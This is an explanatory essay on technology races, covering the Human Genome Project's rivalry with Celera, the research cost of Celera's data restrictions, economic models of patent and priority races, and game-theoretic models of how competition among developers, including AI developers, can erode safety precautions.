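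The reply shows that the public sequence would not simply have reassembled itself, but not that Celera could have managed without it. Celera's 2001 paper contained no assembly made from the company's own reads alone, and Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of the assemblies in it was a pure test of their method. They had a stronger case against the public draft, which by their measurements put a piece in the wrong order about once every 70,000 bases.

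Green also joined the argument in PNAS. According to Maher's *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, Green disputed the common view that Celera's competition had been good for the project, arguing that competition encourages shortcuts. Genome Biology (2002) quotes him as saying that the race had produced "widespread misinformation, exaggerated claims and a compromised product."

In 2004, a nearly complete human sequence made a fairer test of Celera's method possible. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) reported an assembly that Celera's scientists had made without the shredded public sequence. Eichler and colleagues found that the method did very well on 95 percent of the euchromatin but failed on long, almost identical duplications. Olson had therefore been right about a small, difficult part of the genome but wrong about most of the rest.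 Eichler said in The Scientist's *Refining the genome* that the failure was a minor problem for anyone who wasn't interested in those duplications.

Green's fear that nobody would finish the sequence did not come true. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) reports that the finished public sequence covered 99 percent of the euchromatin with 99.99 percent accuracy and 341 gaps. The version that most scientists used until recently still lacked about 200 million bases, roughly the length of chromosome 3. A consortium filled these in by 2022, using machines that could read tens or hundreds of thousands of bases at a time. No such machines existed in 2000, so it would be unfair to blame the race for the missing bases.

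### What Celera's restrictions cost

Most errors in the draft lasted no more than a few years. The economist Heidi Williams found longer-lasting harm from Celera's restrictions on access, which she estimated reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by about 20 to 30 percent (*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, 2013).

From 2001, anyone who agreed not to sell or redistribute Celera's sequence could view it on the company's website or order it on a free DVD. Academics could use it in noncommercial research. Drug companies were paying $5 million to $15 million a year for access to Celera's database, and anyone who wanted to develop a product from the data had to negotiate a license. These terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public laboratories had sequenced it and released the data. Everyone knew the terms would no longer matter at all by 2003,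 but Venter said the drug companies signed up anyway because "they didn't want to wait for it."

Williams identified 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total, that only Celera had sequenced in 2001. She compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project first released that year. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the public project's genes. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the public project's. If the Celera genes had matched those rates, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

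Celera's genes may just have been less interesting, because the public laboratories had gone after some medically important genes first, such as the one for Huntington's disease. Scientists had published fewer papers about Celera's genes even before 2001. When Williams adjusted for this, the gaps shrank but remained, ranging from about 12 percent for papers to about 35 percent for the chance that scientists had found at least a tentative link between the gene and a trait.

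She also followed the same genes over time. Researchers published about 0.11 fewer papers a year on a gene while Celera's terms applied to it, a large difference given the average of 0.24 per gene. Research increased in the first year after the gene became public and stayed higher. Researchers don't seem to have been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, because that would have caused only a brief surge.

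Her most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict its release year. Research on each group rose in the year of its release. After that, scientists published about as much on one group as on the other, but through the end of the decade they knew of fewer links to traits for the genes released in 2003. The results are consistent with an extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of about a year's progress.

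Free access for academics did not prevent this. Williams suggests that the terms were confusing. One scientist was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to develop products, and a company that had already invested in a test would have a weak bargaining position when it asked Celera for a license.

Some of the lost research may have moved to other genes, which would make the total loss smaller. Williams also did not estimate whether Celera's entry was good or bad overall. If Celera sped up the sequencing of most of the genome by a year or two, that could easily outweigh a loss on 6 percent of the genes. She argues that society might have had both the faster sequencing and open access to the data, for instance if a government had paid Celera a lump sum to release it.

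Her findings don't apply to every kind of gene ownership. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and also used differences in strictness between patent examiners. They found that, on average, gene patents had little effect on later research and products. The difference may be because a patent makes the sequence public, while Celera limited what people could do with the data itself. The public scientists had good reason to worry about Celera's database but may have worried too much about patents. Celera applied for many, but the patent office rejected most of them.

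### Ethics and the law

Sequencing also made people worry that employers and insurers would use their genes against them. From the beginning, the public project's American funders set aside part of their budgets, eventually 5 percent at the NIH, for research on such ethical, legal and social questions. Because the share was fixed, the ethics program's funding grew with the sequencing budget, and the laboratories couldn't take its money to catch up with Celera. But the program funded studies and advice, and had no power to delay the sequencing until Congress acted on them.

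Congress was slow to act. At the June 1998 hearing Representative Tim Roemer complained that "issues of privacy have never been fully addressed." In 2001 Collins was still arguing that ethical and legal problems deserved as much emphasis as the science. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act became law only in 2008. It bars health insurers and most employers from discriminating based on genes, but it doesn't cover life insurance.

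The law against genetic discrimination came eight years after the draft genome, but the race explains little of that delay. Members of Congress had been introducing bills against such discrimination since the mid-1990s, before Celera existed, and they failed for political reasons. If the race brought the genome forward by two years, it accounts for at most two of the eight. An employer also can't discriminate with a reference sequence alone. It needs a particular person's test results, and such tests were still expensive and fairly rare in 2000.

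### What the case says about races

The genome race is good evidence that competition speeds up development, though Celera caused only part of the acceleration. The evidence that competition makes developers less careful is more mixed. Some laboratories temporarily gave up careful finishing because they feared losing their funding, which led directly to the false duplications that Eichler reported. But Waterston had wanted a quick draft since 1994, before Celera existed. The project also kept its final standard of accuracy, so competition changed the order of the work more than the end product.

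The genome race counts against the strong claim that intentions make no difference to how a race turns out. Sulston had to hurry, but what he and his colleagues wanted still greatly affected the outcome. They kept releasing their data every day, even though this helped Celera, and they kept working after Celera stopped in 2001. As a result, Celera's terms covered only 6 percent of the genes, for no more than two years. If the public laboratories had cared only about finishing first, they might have stopped after sharing the credit in 2000, and Celera could have charged for far more of the genome for much longer.

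The genome race has limited lessons for more dangerous technologies. Releasing a draft and fixing it later made some sense because a laboratory that publishes a wrong sequence can correct it the following year. That would be a terrible policy for something that could kill people before anyone fixes it. Waterston and colleagues ended their article with the advice that "when speed truly matters, openness is the answer." Openness worked well for the genome because almost anyone could be trusted with the data, but publishing daily progress on a new weapon would be much riskier.

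## Why rivals invest more and move sooner than they would together

Economists had explained why competition makes rivals hurry long before Celera's arrival in 1998 pushed the public laboratories to do so. A company in a patent race gains partly by taking the prize from its rival. That part of its gain is the rival's loss, so each company has a reason to spend more on speed than would be best for the two together. Loury (1979) showed this in *Market Structure And Innovation*, which presented one of the first models of a patent race.

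### Loury's patent race

Suppose the two bicycle companies don't know how long it will take to invent the fast-charging battery. Each pays an amount *x* at the start for engineers and equipment. This spending determines its hazard rate *h*, the chance per year of making the discovery if it hasn't already. A company with a steady rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average. The first to invent the battery wins a prize *V*, and the other gets nothing.

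Let *a* be the rival's rate, or the sum of the rates if there are several rivals. The company's chance of winning is its share of the total rate, *h*/(*a* + *h*). It also cares when the prize arrives, because it discounts future money at a rate *r* per year. On average, discounting shrinks the prize to a fraction (*a* + *h*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*) of its full value, which is closer to 1 the sooner someone is likely to succeed. Multiplying the prize by both fractions and subtracting the cost gives the company's expected profit:

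*V* · *h*/(*r* + *a* + *h*) − *x*

If the company raises its rate slightly, its expected winnings rise by *V*(*r* + *a*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*)² per unit of extra rate. Its rival's expected winnings fall by *V* · *a*/(*r* + *a* + *h*)², because the rival is now less likely to win. The pair therefore gains only the difference, *V* · *r*/(*r* + *a* + *h*)², which is the benefit of having the battery sooner. The company counts its full gain without subtracting its rival's loss.

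Suppose the prize is $8 million and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. Let the hazard rate be the square root of spending in millions of dollars, *h*(*x*) = √*x*, so a company must spend four times as much to double its rate. In the Nash equilibrium, each company spends about $1 million and has a hazard rate of about 1.0. If one company then speeds up slightly, ten elevenths of its gain comes out of its rival's expected winnings.

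If the companies chose their spending together to maximize joint profit, each would spend about $190,000 and have a rate of 0.43. The table compares these results with what one company would do alone and what three would do in a race.

| | Rate per company | Total spending ($ million) | Expected wait (years) | Combined expected profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.49 | 6.5 |
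| Two planning together | 0.43 | 0.37 | 1.16 | 6.8 |
| Two racing | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| Three racing | 0.93 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 5.1 |

Racing gets the two companies the battery about eight months sooner. The earlier date makes the prize worth about $450,000 more to the pair in today's money, but racing costs them an extra $1.6 million.

The companies would find it hard to stick to the joint plan. If both keep to a rate of 0.43, each expects a profit of $3.4 million. A company that secretly raises its rate to 1.0 expects $4.2 million, and its rival's expected profit falls to $2.1 million. If both raise their rates to 1.0, each expects $2.8 million. With only these two rates to choose from, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

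The last row shows Loury's finding that each new competitor beyond the second leads the others to spend a little less, but the discovery still comes sooner because more companies are trying. A third company would join this race because it could expect to make $1.7 million, even though its entry lowers the total for everyone. Loury found that free entry brings in too many companies for the same reason that each company spends too much.

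The companies don't have to be reckless for any of this to happen, but they do have to care who wins. Suppose one company values the discovery at $8 million whichever of them makes it. It would cut its rate to about 0.25, because its rival would probably succeed anyway, while the rival would slow only to 0.9. The expected wait would rise from 0.5 years to almost 0.9, and the rival would win nearly four times out of five. So if one company stopped caring who won, the race would slow considerably but not end. Sulston, by contrast, did care who finished first, because he expected Celera to restrict its data.

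### Whether faster is too fast

The joint plan is best for the two companies, but it may be too slow for everyone else. Cyclists may get much more out of the battery than they pay for it, and other engineers can learn from the design. In the example, if the battery is worth more than about $29 million to society, the race is better for society than the joint plan. If it is worth more than about $88 million, or eleven times the prize, even the race is too slow.

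Such gaps between private and public value seem to be common. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reports that studies find a higher return to society from research and development than to the firms that pay for it. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) compares the profits that firms take from one another with the knowledge that spills over to others. Most studies find that the spillovers are larger, so firms invest too little overall. The extra spending that competition causes may well be good for an ordinary technology, then, but it may not be for a dangerous one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the firms push the technology.

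### When a rival makes no difference

In Loury's model, no company can pull ahead during the race. The chance of success depends only on how much money each company paid at the start, so it is the same after a year without a discovery as it was on the first day. In real projects, companies learn as they work, and one can fall so far behind that it gives up.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race between firms to patent an invention. In one version, the invention takes a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can take one step, take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, or do nothing. Firms see their rivals' choices only after the period ends.

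Suppose the prize is $20 million, a single step costs $1 million and a double step costs $3 million. If two firms are level with four steps to go, both take double steps. Each spends $6 million for an even chance of winning, so each expects a profit of $4 million. But if one firm is two or more steps behind, it drops out, because the leader could always respond in time to stay ahead. The leader then takes its four remaining steps one at a time and makes $16 million. If the follower is only one step behind, it sometimes drops out and sometimes takes double steps, and the leader has to guess which.

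The follower stays in only because it might catch up before the leader notices. The sooner each firm learns of the other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to make a rival quit. If each firm could watch the other continuously, even the smallest head start would be enough. Secrecy therefore helps keep this kind of race going. A larger prize makes evenly matched firms sprint for longer, but it has no effect once one firm is two steps behind.

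Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, finding that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race, in which the leading boat doesn't need to put up more sail as long as it can block the wind of the boats behind.

Luck makes it harder to shut a rival out. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the follower can still catch up by chance. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. But Gilbert describes later simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which the follower sometimes works harder, because the leader can ease off and rely on what it already knows. Economic theory therefore gives no general rule about who speeds up. That depends on how much past work improves the chance of success and how much is left to luck.

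The genome race was more like the close contests. Venter was inviting the public laboratories to drop out when he suggested that they sequence the mouse instead. But they still had most of their work to do and Celera hadn't started, so neither side had a decisive lead. The public scientists also wanted a freely available sequence to exist even if Celera finished first, so coming second was worth something to them, unlike in the patent models, where it is worth nothing.

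### Competition across whole industries

A company that already dominates a market may have little reason to hurry until a rival appears. Suppose it makes $5 million from an old battery and could make $8 million from a new one that would replace it. If nobody else is working on the new battery, inventing it adds only $3 million. If a rival is sure to invent it should the company fail to, the company would also lose the $5 million, so inventing it first is worth the full $8 million. Gilbert traces the argument about the company without a rival to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm does, because the new profits replace its old ones.

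Competition can also make inventing less worthwhile by cutting the profit an inventor can expect afterward. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for both effects in data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were in each of 17 industries, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. Innovation rose with competition until margins were down to about 5 percent of sales, then fell as competition increased further, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

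Their explanation is that competition affects a firm differently depending on whether it is level with its rival or behind. Firms with equally good technology innovate to escape a price war with each other. A firm that has fallen behind already makes little money, and tough competition means it will make little even after it catches up, so it tries less. More competition therefore spurs innovation when competition is weak, because firms are then level most of the time. When competition is already fierce, one firm is usually ahead, and more competition mainly discourages the firm behind.

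Innovation can itself affect competition, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatizations under Margaret Thatcher and the opening of the European single market, and still found an upside-down U. Griffith and Van Reenen cite two studies that disagree, one that found a negative relationship in American data and another that found a positive one in Spanish data. They judge that the upside-down U has "held up reasonably well," though Griffith co-wrote the original study. They add that the average effect of competition is more often positive than negative.

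The study supports the view that competition often, but not always, speeds up technology. It is only indirect evidence about races, because it counts patents across whole industries and doesn't measure how quickly firms reached a particular advance. Margins can also be thin in a market where no two firms are pursuing the same invention.

### Racing for credit

Scientists usually can't sell a discovery, so they race for credit. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that a scientist's only property right is "the recognition by others" of their part in the result, as quoted in Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). Hill and Stein also summarize an argument by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David for why the first team might get all the credit. A team that publishes second can't prove that it would have succeeded without reading the first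 team's paper.

If the first team got everything, Loury's model would apply to science with little change. To find out, Hill and Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these scientists to upload their results to a public database, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears. Sometimes two teams upload the same structure before either result is public, so both have done the work independently but one will come second.

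Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing paper was only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but about 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. It received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, so it still got 44 percent of the pair's total. Most of the citation gap came from the decisions of journal editors and reviewers, since the gap was only 4 percent among papers in the same journal.

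Five years after losing a race, scientists were about 6 percent less likely to be adding structures to the database, and their later work received 20 percent fewer citations. The citation loss was 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for experienced scientists. When a little-known laboratory beat a famous one, it still got less than half of the citations.

Hill and Stein found that the outcomes were very hard to predict from the teams' records, so differences in scientific ability probably explain little of the gap between winners and losers. Their main results cover only teams that had already finished their work. Teams that lost at an earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to upload their results, partly because they added more structures and more analysis to make up for coming second. The penalty for losing could be larger or smaller in other fields.

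Scientists overestimate both the chance that a rival will publish first and the penalty if one does. Hill and Stein asked 822 scientists to imagine they had just submitted a paper. On average, the scientists put the chance of a rival publishing first at 27 percent, when the real figure was about 3 percent. They expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, almost three times the real penalty.

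Loury's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose each of two teams values winning at 8, as in the battery example, and losing at some fraction of that. If the loser gets nothing, each team works at a rate of 1.0. If the loser gets 41 percent of what the winner gets, as the scientists believed, the rate falls to 0.80. At the real figure of 79 percent, it falls to 0.57. Citations are a crude measure of what scientists want, since they also compete for jobs and prizes. But in this example, teams that learned the real figure would slow down by more than a quarter, even though they wanted credit as much as before.

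## How competition lowers precautions

In Loury's model, a company can speed up only by spending more money. In practice, it can also skip tests, which has no downside for the company unless something goes wrong. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. The paper is about AI, but its mathematics would apply to any technology where the first to develop it gains a lot and rushing is dangerous.

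### A race in which caution slows everyone down

Several teams compete to build a technology first. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum *µ*. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

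Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The bicycle companies fit this model if a fire in the first fast-charging battery on the market would lead governments to ban all such batteries, so that both companies lost everything. A company with no rival to beat would take full precautions, so any shortfall in precautions in the model is due to competition, as the precaution claim requires.

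Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the team gains *ε* · *se*/*µ*. But it is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In the Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

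*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

Teams therefore take more precautions when their capabilities differ more, and fewer when they have more rivals or feel more enmity toward each other. If the formula gives more than 1, they take full precautions.

With *µ* = 0.5, two teams and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. Starting from full precautions, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains 2 percentage points in its chance of winning, which is worth 0.02, and loses only 0.005 from the added danger. The same is true of its rival, so both keep cutting. They stop at 0.25 because the danger has reduced the value of winning to a quarter of what it was, and another cut would not raise a team's expected payoff. Each team then expects a payoff of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

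The 75 percent figure assumes *µ* = 0.5, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team twice as much as being the most capable team instead of the least capable. Such a technology would be unusual, so the figure is not a forecast. With *µ* = 2, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions even at an enmity of 1.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams that know their own capability but not their rivals' (private information). Each team then chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *c* is its capability, *e* is the level of enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

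If every team knows every team's capability (public information), the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second-best team, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team won't try to overtake if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level, or at 1 if *Δ*/*e* is greater than 1.

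The table gives the risk of disaster with *µ* = 0.5.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team might be the strongest, in which case it would win anyway and cutting precautions would only add danger. A team that learns it is weak loses this reason for caution, but one that learns it is strong doesn't become more careful. At an enmity of 1, a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.25, the same as if it knew nothing, because slightly weaker rivals would overtake it if it took more precautions.

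With public information, the danger comes from close races. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.05 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.05 without risking its lead. With two teams the lead averages one sixth, which gives the 83 percent in the table.

Knowing more doesn't always make the race more dangerous, although Armstrong and colleagues summarize their result that way. Under their own formulas, public information is safer than private information at an enmity of 0.5, because the second team is more willing to let the leader win and the leader can see how much caution its lead allows. With *µ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, public information is more dangerous. The risk for two teams is then 42 percent, compared with 33 percent with private information.

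Adding teams usually raises the risk but sometimes lowers it. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and when capability matters a lot, a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With *µ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, unless the risk is already zero, because each team has less to gain from beating its rival. In the two-team example with no information, halving enmity doubles the safety level, and the teams take full precautions once enmity falls to 0.25. The model therefore does not support the strong intent claim, since the outcome depends heavily on what the teams want.

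However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that enmity can be high because the technology would give the winner a large advantage, and not only because the competitors are hostile. Two companies whose managers are good friends would have high enmity in this sense if the loser was certain to go bankrupt.

### Adding luck

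In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in precautions can decide a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states in which luck also matters. A lead in score raises a state's chance of winning, and raises it more when the race is more decisive. When their measure of decisiveness is 1, a state that leads by 0.25 has a 56 percent chance of winning, and when the measure is 10, the chance is 92 percent. As the measure grows without limit, their model becomes the 2013 model.

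Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state has little reason to drop a test if doing so barely changes its chance of winning. Luck also affects whether public information is safer than private information. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, public information is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Even then the difference can be small. If luck plays no part, the 2013 formulas put both risks at about 49 percent in this example. The warning about sharing information therefore depends on small leads being decisive, which is more likely near the end of a project, when everyone knows what remains to be done, than at the start.

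Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the atomic bomb followed this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. They became more secretive as a bomb began to look feasible. But the war was also spreading, so this is weak evidence for the effect of decisiveness.

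### Who can cause the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a losing company may also have run dangerous experiments or sold a dangerous product, so Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions too. If both sides' precautions matter equally, the risk in the two-team example with no information rises from 75 to 87.5 percent at an enmity of 1, and from 50 to 62.5 percent at an enmity of 0.5. Part of the benefit of each team's caution now goes to making its rival's victory safer.

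Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the least careful competitor sets the risk for everyone. Each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms all the competitors. If a rival is already less careful, a competitor's own restrictions protect nobody and only make it more likely to lose. In equilibrium, all competitors therefore choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. If all the others have dropped every restriction, the remaining competitor has no reason to keep its own.

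Polborn finds that a race is most dangerous with two competitors, and that each competitor becomes more careful as more join. With *N* evenly matched competitors, one that loosens its restrictions a little improves its chance of winning by an amount proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The added danger doesn't shrink nearly as much, because a catastrophe is just as bad however many competitors there are. This makes two the worst number only if even the most reckless competitor values winning less than it fears a catastrophe.

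In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Polborn's earlier model. They find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms makes a catastrophe more likely. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed when it has more rivals. The result depends on speed and safety competing for the same money. Polborn's earlier model has no budget, and the only downside of tighter restrictions is a loss of competitive strength. Neither model can show whether a real industry would be safer with two companies or ten until it is known which model describes that industry better.

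In the 2026 model, firms in a large enough industry race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can make a catastrophe less likely, because they spend some of the extra money on safety.

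Precautions may need time as well as money. In Gan's example of three AI companies, racing leads to a catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Making every company devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, up from 5 percent, lowers this only to 54 percent if they remain free to race. The fivefold increase in computing power makes the companies learn about safety only about 1.6 times as fast. If they keep to the original 5 percent but agree on the pace that is best for them jointly, the risk falls to 4 percent. These numbers come from assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, not from measurements. But they show that a rule could greatly increase spending on precautions and still leave most of the danger, if what the companies lack is time to learn.

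### Customers, courts and rivals who go first

In the 2013 model, nobody buys the technology, sues its maker or learns from a rival's accident, and every precaution slows its developer down. But many real precautions also make the product better. A bicycle battery that never catches fire is easier to sell, and a company that finds a fault early may avoid months of redesign. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about AI, where spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality. It predicts that fierce competition will increase safety investment for many kinds of accident.

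The argument is weaker for rare catastrophes, because customers may not see the risk until the harm is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. It also warns that a company may lose customers to less cautious rivals if it delays a release for more testing. So competition may well weaken the precautions that customers can't judge, even if it improves the ones they can.

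*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds courts and testing. Two firms can each release an AI product now, or test it first and release it later. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and can withdraw it. The two products are likely to share flaws, so each firm can learn about its own product from the other's release.

If tests are perfect, the two firms would make the most money in total if both waited to test their products. But the first to release gains a larger share of the market, so both may release untested products. Sometimes a firm does this only because it expects the other to, much as in an assurance game. If tests are unreliable, competition can instead make the firms release later than would be best for the two of them, because each would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe.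 If the product is very likely to be unsafe, neither firm releases it early, with or without competition.

This last result limits the claim that competition lowers precautions, but it depends on the firm paying for enough of the harm and being able to withdraw the product. Liability and withdrawal would not help much with an accident that bankrupts the firm or that nobody can reverse.

### When regulation helps

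Forcing developers to be careful could do more harm than good, even if competition makes them less careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulation helps. In its model, developers either follow safety procedures or ignore them to go faster, and a developer that ignores them risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing best.

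Suppose that ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and that the race is short, so the final prize matters much more than any income along the way. If both developers ignore safety, they finish in two thirds of the time. As long as the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, the time saved outweighs the risk, and a rule against ignoring safety would make the developers worse off.

However, each developer has a reason to be unsafe even when the chance of a setback is well above 33 percent. If its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, or a quarter on average. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize or half of it, or three quarters on average. That average, multiplied by 1.5 for the extra speed and by the chance of avoiding a setback, stays above a quarter until the chance of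 a setback reaches 78 percent. Regulation helps between 33 and 78 percent, where the developers would do better if they were all safe but drift toward being unsafe. Above 78 percent, they are safe without regulation.

The 33 percent threshold reflects only the developers' gains and losses. Han and colleagues find that it stays the same if the developers share the damage from a setback. But if an accident also hurt customers or bystanders, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. A small chance of killing thousands of people could justify a rule that the developers would rather not have.

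The length of the race also affects precautions. In a long race, developers care more about their income along the way, and they lose some of it whenever someone catches them ignoring safety. Careful behavior then spreads more easily, and Han and colleagues find cases where developers are more cautious than is good for them. Developers in a long race can also respond to a rival's last move, which is impossible in the 2013 model because each team chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and finds that both racing and pausing can be equilibria.

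### Safer technology and riskier use

Making a technology safer doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. At each point, a state can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both.

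Suppose enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, neither state uses it until it has fully mastered the technology. Between about 17 and 20 percent, they use it only if the trailing state catches up. Below that, both use it from the start. Research that lowers the danger of each use from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements do reduce the total risk, because both states are already using the most powerful version from the start.

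This result depends on the danger initially deterring the states from using the powerful version. Highly hostile states are more likely to be using it already, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who are only moderately hostile.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the 2013 model about close races. In the 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues find that a public race is most dangerous when the teams are level, but those teams never learn anything new. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states become better at using the technology safely. If enmity is high, a state that is somewhat behind may gamble on a version it barely understands, and become more careful once it catches up, because it can then get the same performance with less danger. A state that is far behind, or only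 moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

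## What data and experiments show about competition and corner-cutting

Models like these show how competition would affect precautions if their assumptions held, but not how often those assumptions hold. This is hard to learn from real projects because companies seldom record the tests they skip, and because the projects that attract the most rivals may also be the most difficult, so they might turn out worse even if nobody hurried. Structural biology, where Hill and Stein measured how much researchers lose by coming second, provides some of the best evidence because its public database of protein shapes includes quality scores for each result.

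### Rushed proteins

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, start from a trade-off. A scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but gives rivals more time to publish first. Suppose another month would raise the quality of the work from 80 to 82 percent of its potential but lower the chance of finishing first from 60 to 50 percent. If the runner-up gets 79 percent as much credit as the winner, which is roughly true of citations, the extra month is just worthwhile, because quality rises by 2.5 percent and the expected share of the credit falls by 2.3 percent. But if the scientist believes the runner-up gets only 41 percent, as scientists tend to, the expected share falls by 7.7 percent and it is better to publish now.

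This reasoning has a perverse consequence. Important projects attract the most rivals, so scientists should rush them the most and do them worst.

Biologists have mostly used X-ray crystallography to work out the shapes of proteins. They grow a crystal of the protein, which takes a lot of trial and error, and fire X-rays at it. The atoms scatter the X-rays into a pattern of spots. The biologists then build a model of where the atoms are and adjust it until it fits the pattern. Someone in a hurry can settle for a poor crystal or stop adjusting the model too soon.

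The database, called the Protein Data Bank, checks every structure with the same software. Hill and Stein combined three of its scores into an index of quality:

- Resolution is the finest detail in the X-ray data, measured in angstroms (ten-billionths of a meter). Below 1.5 angstroms the data show individual atoms, and above 4 the position of any one atom is meaningless.
- A second score tests the model against about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside while building it.
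- The third counts places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, which usually means a mistake.

None of these scores depends on how important the protein is, and scientists can't inflate them.

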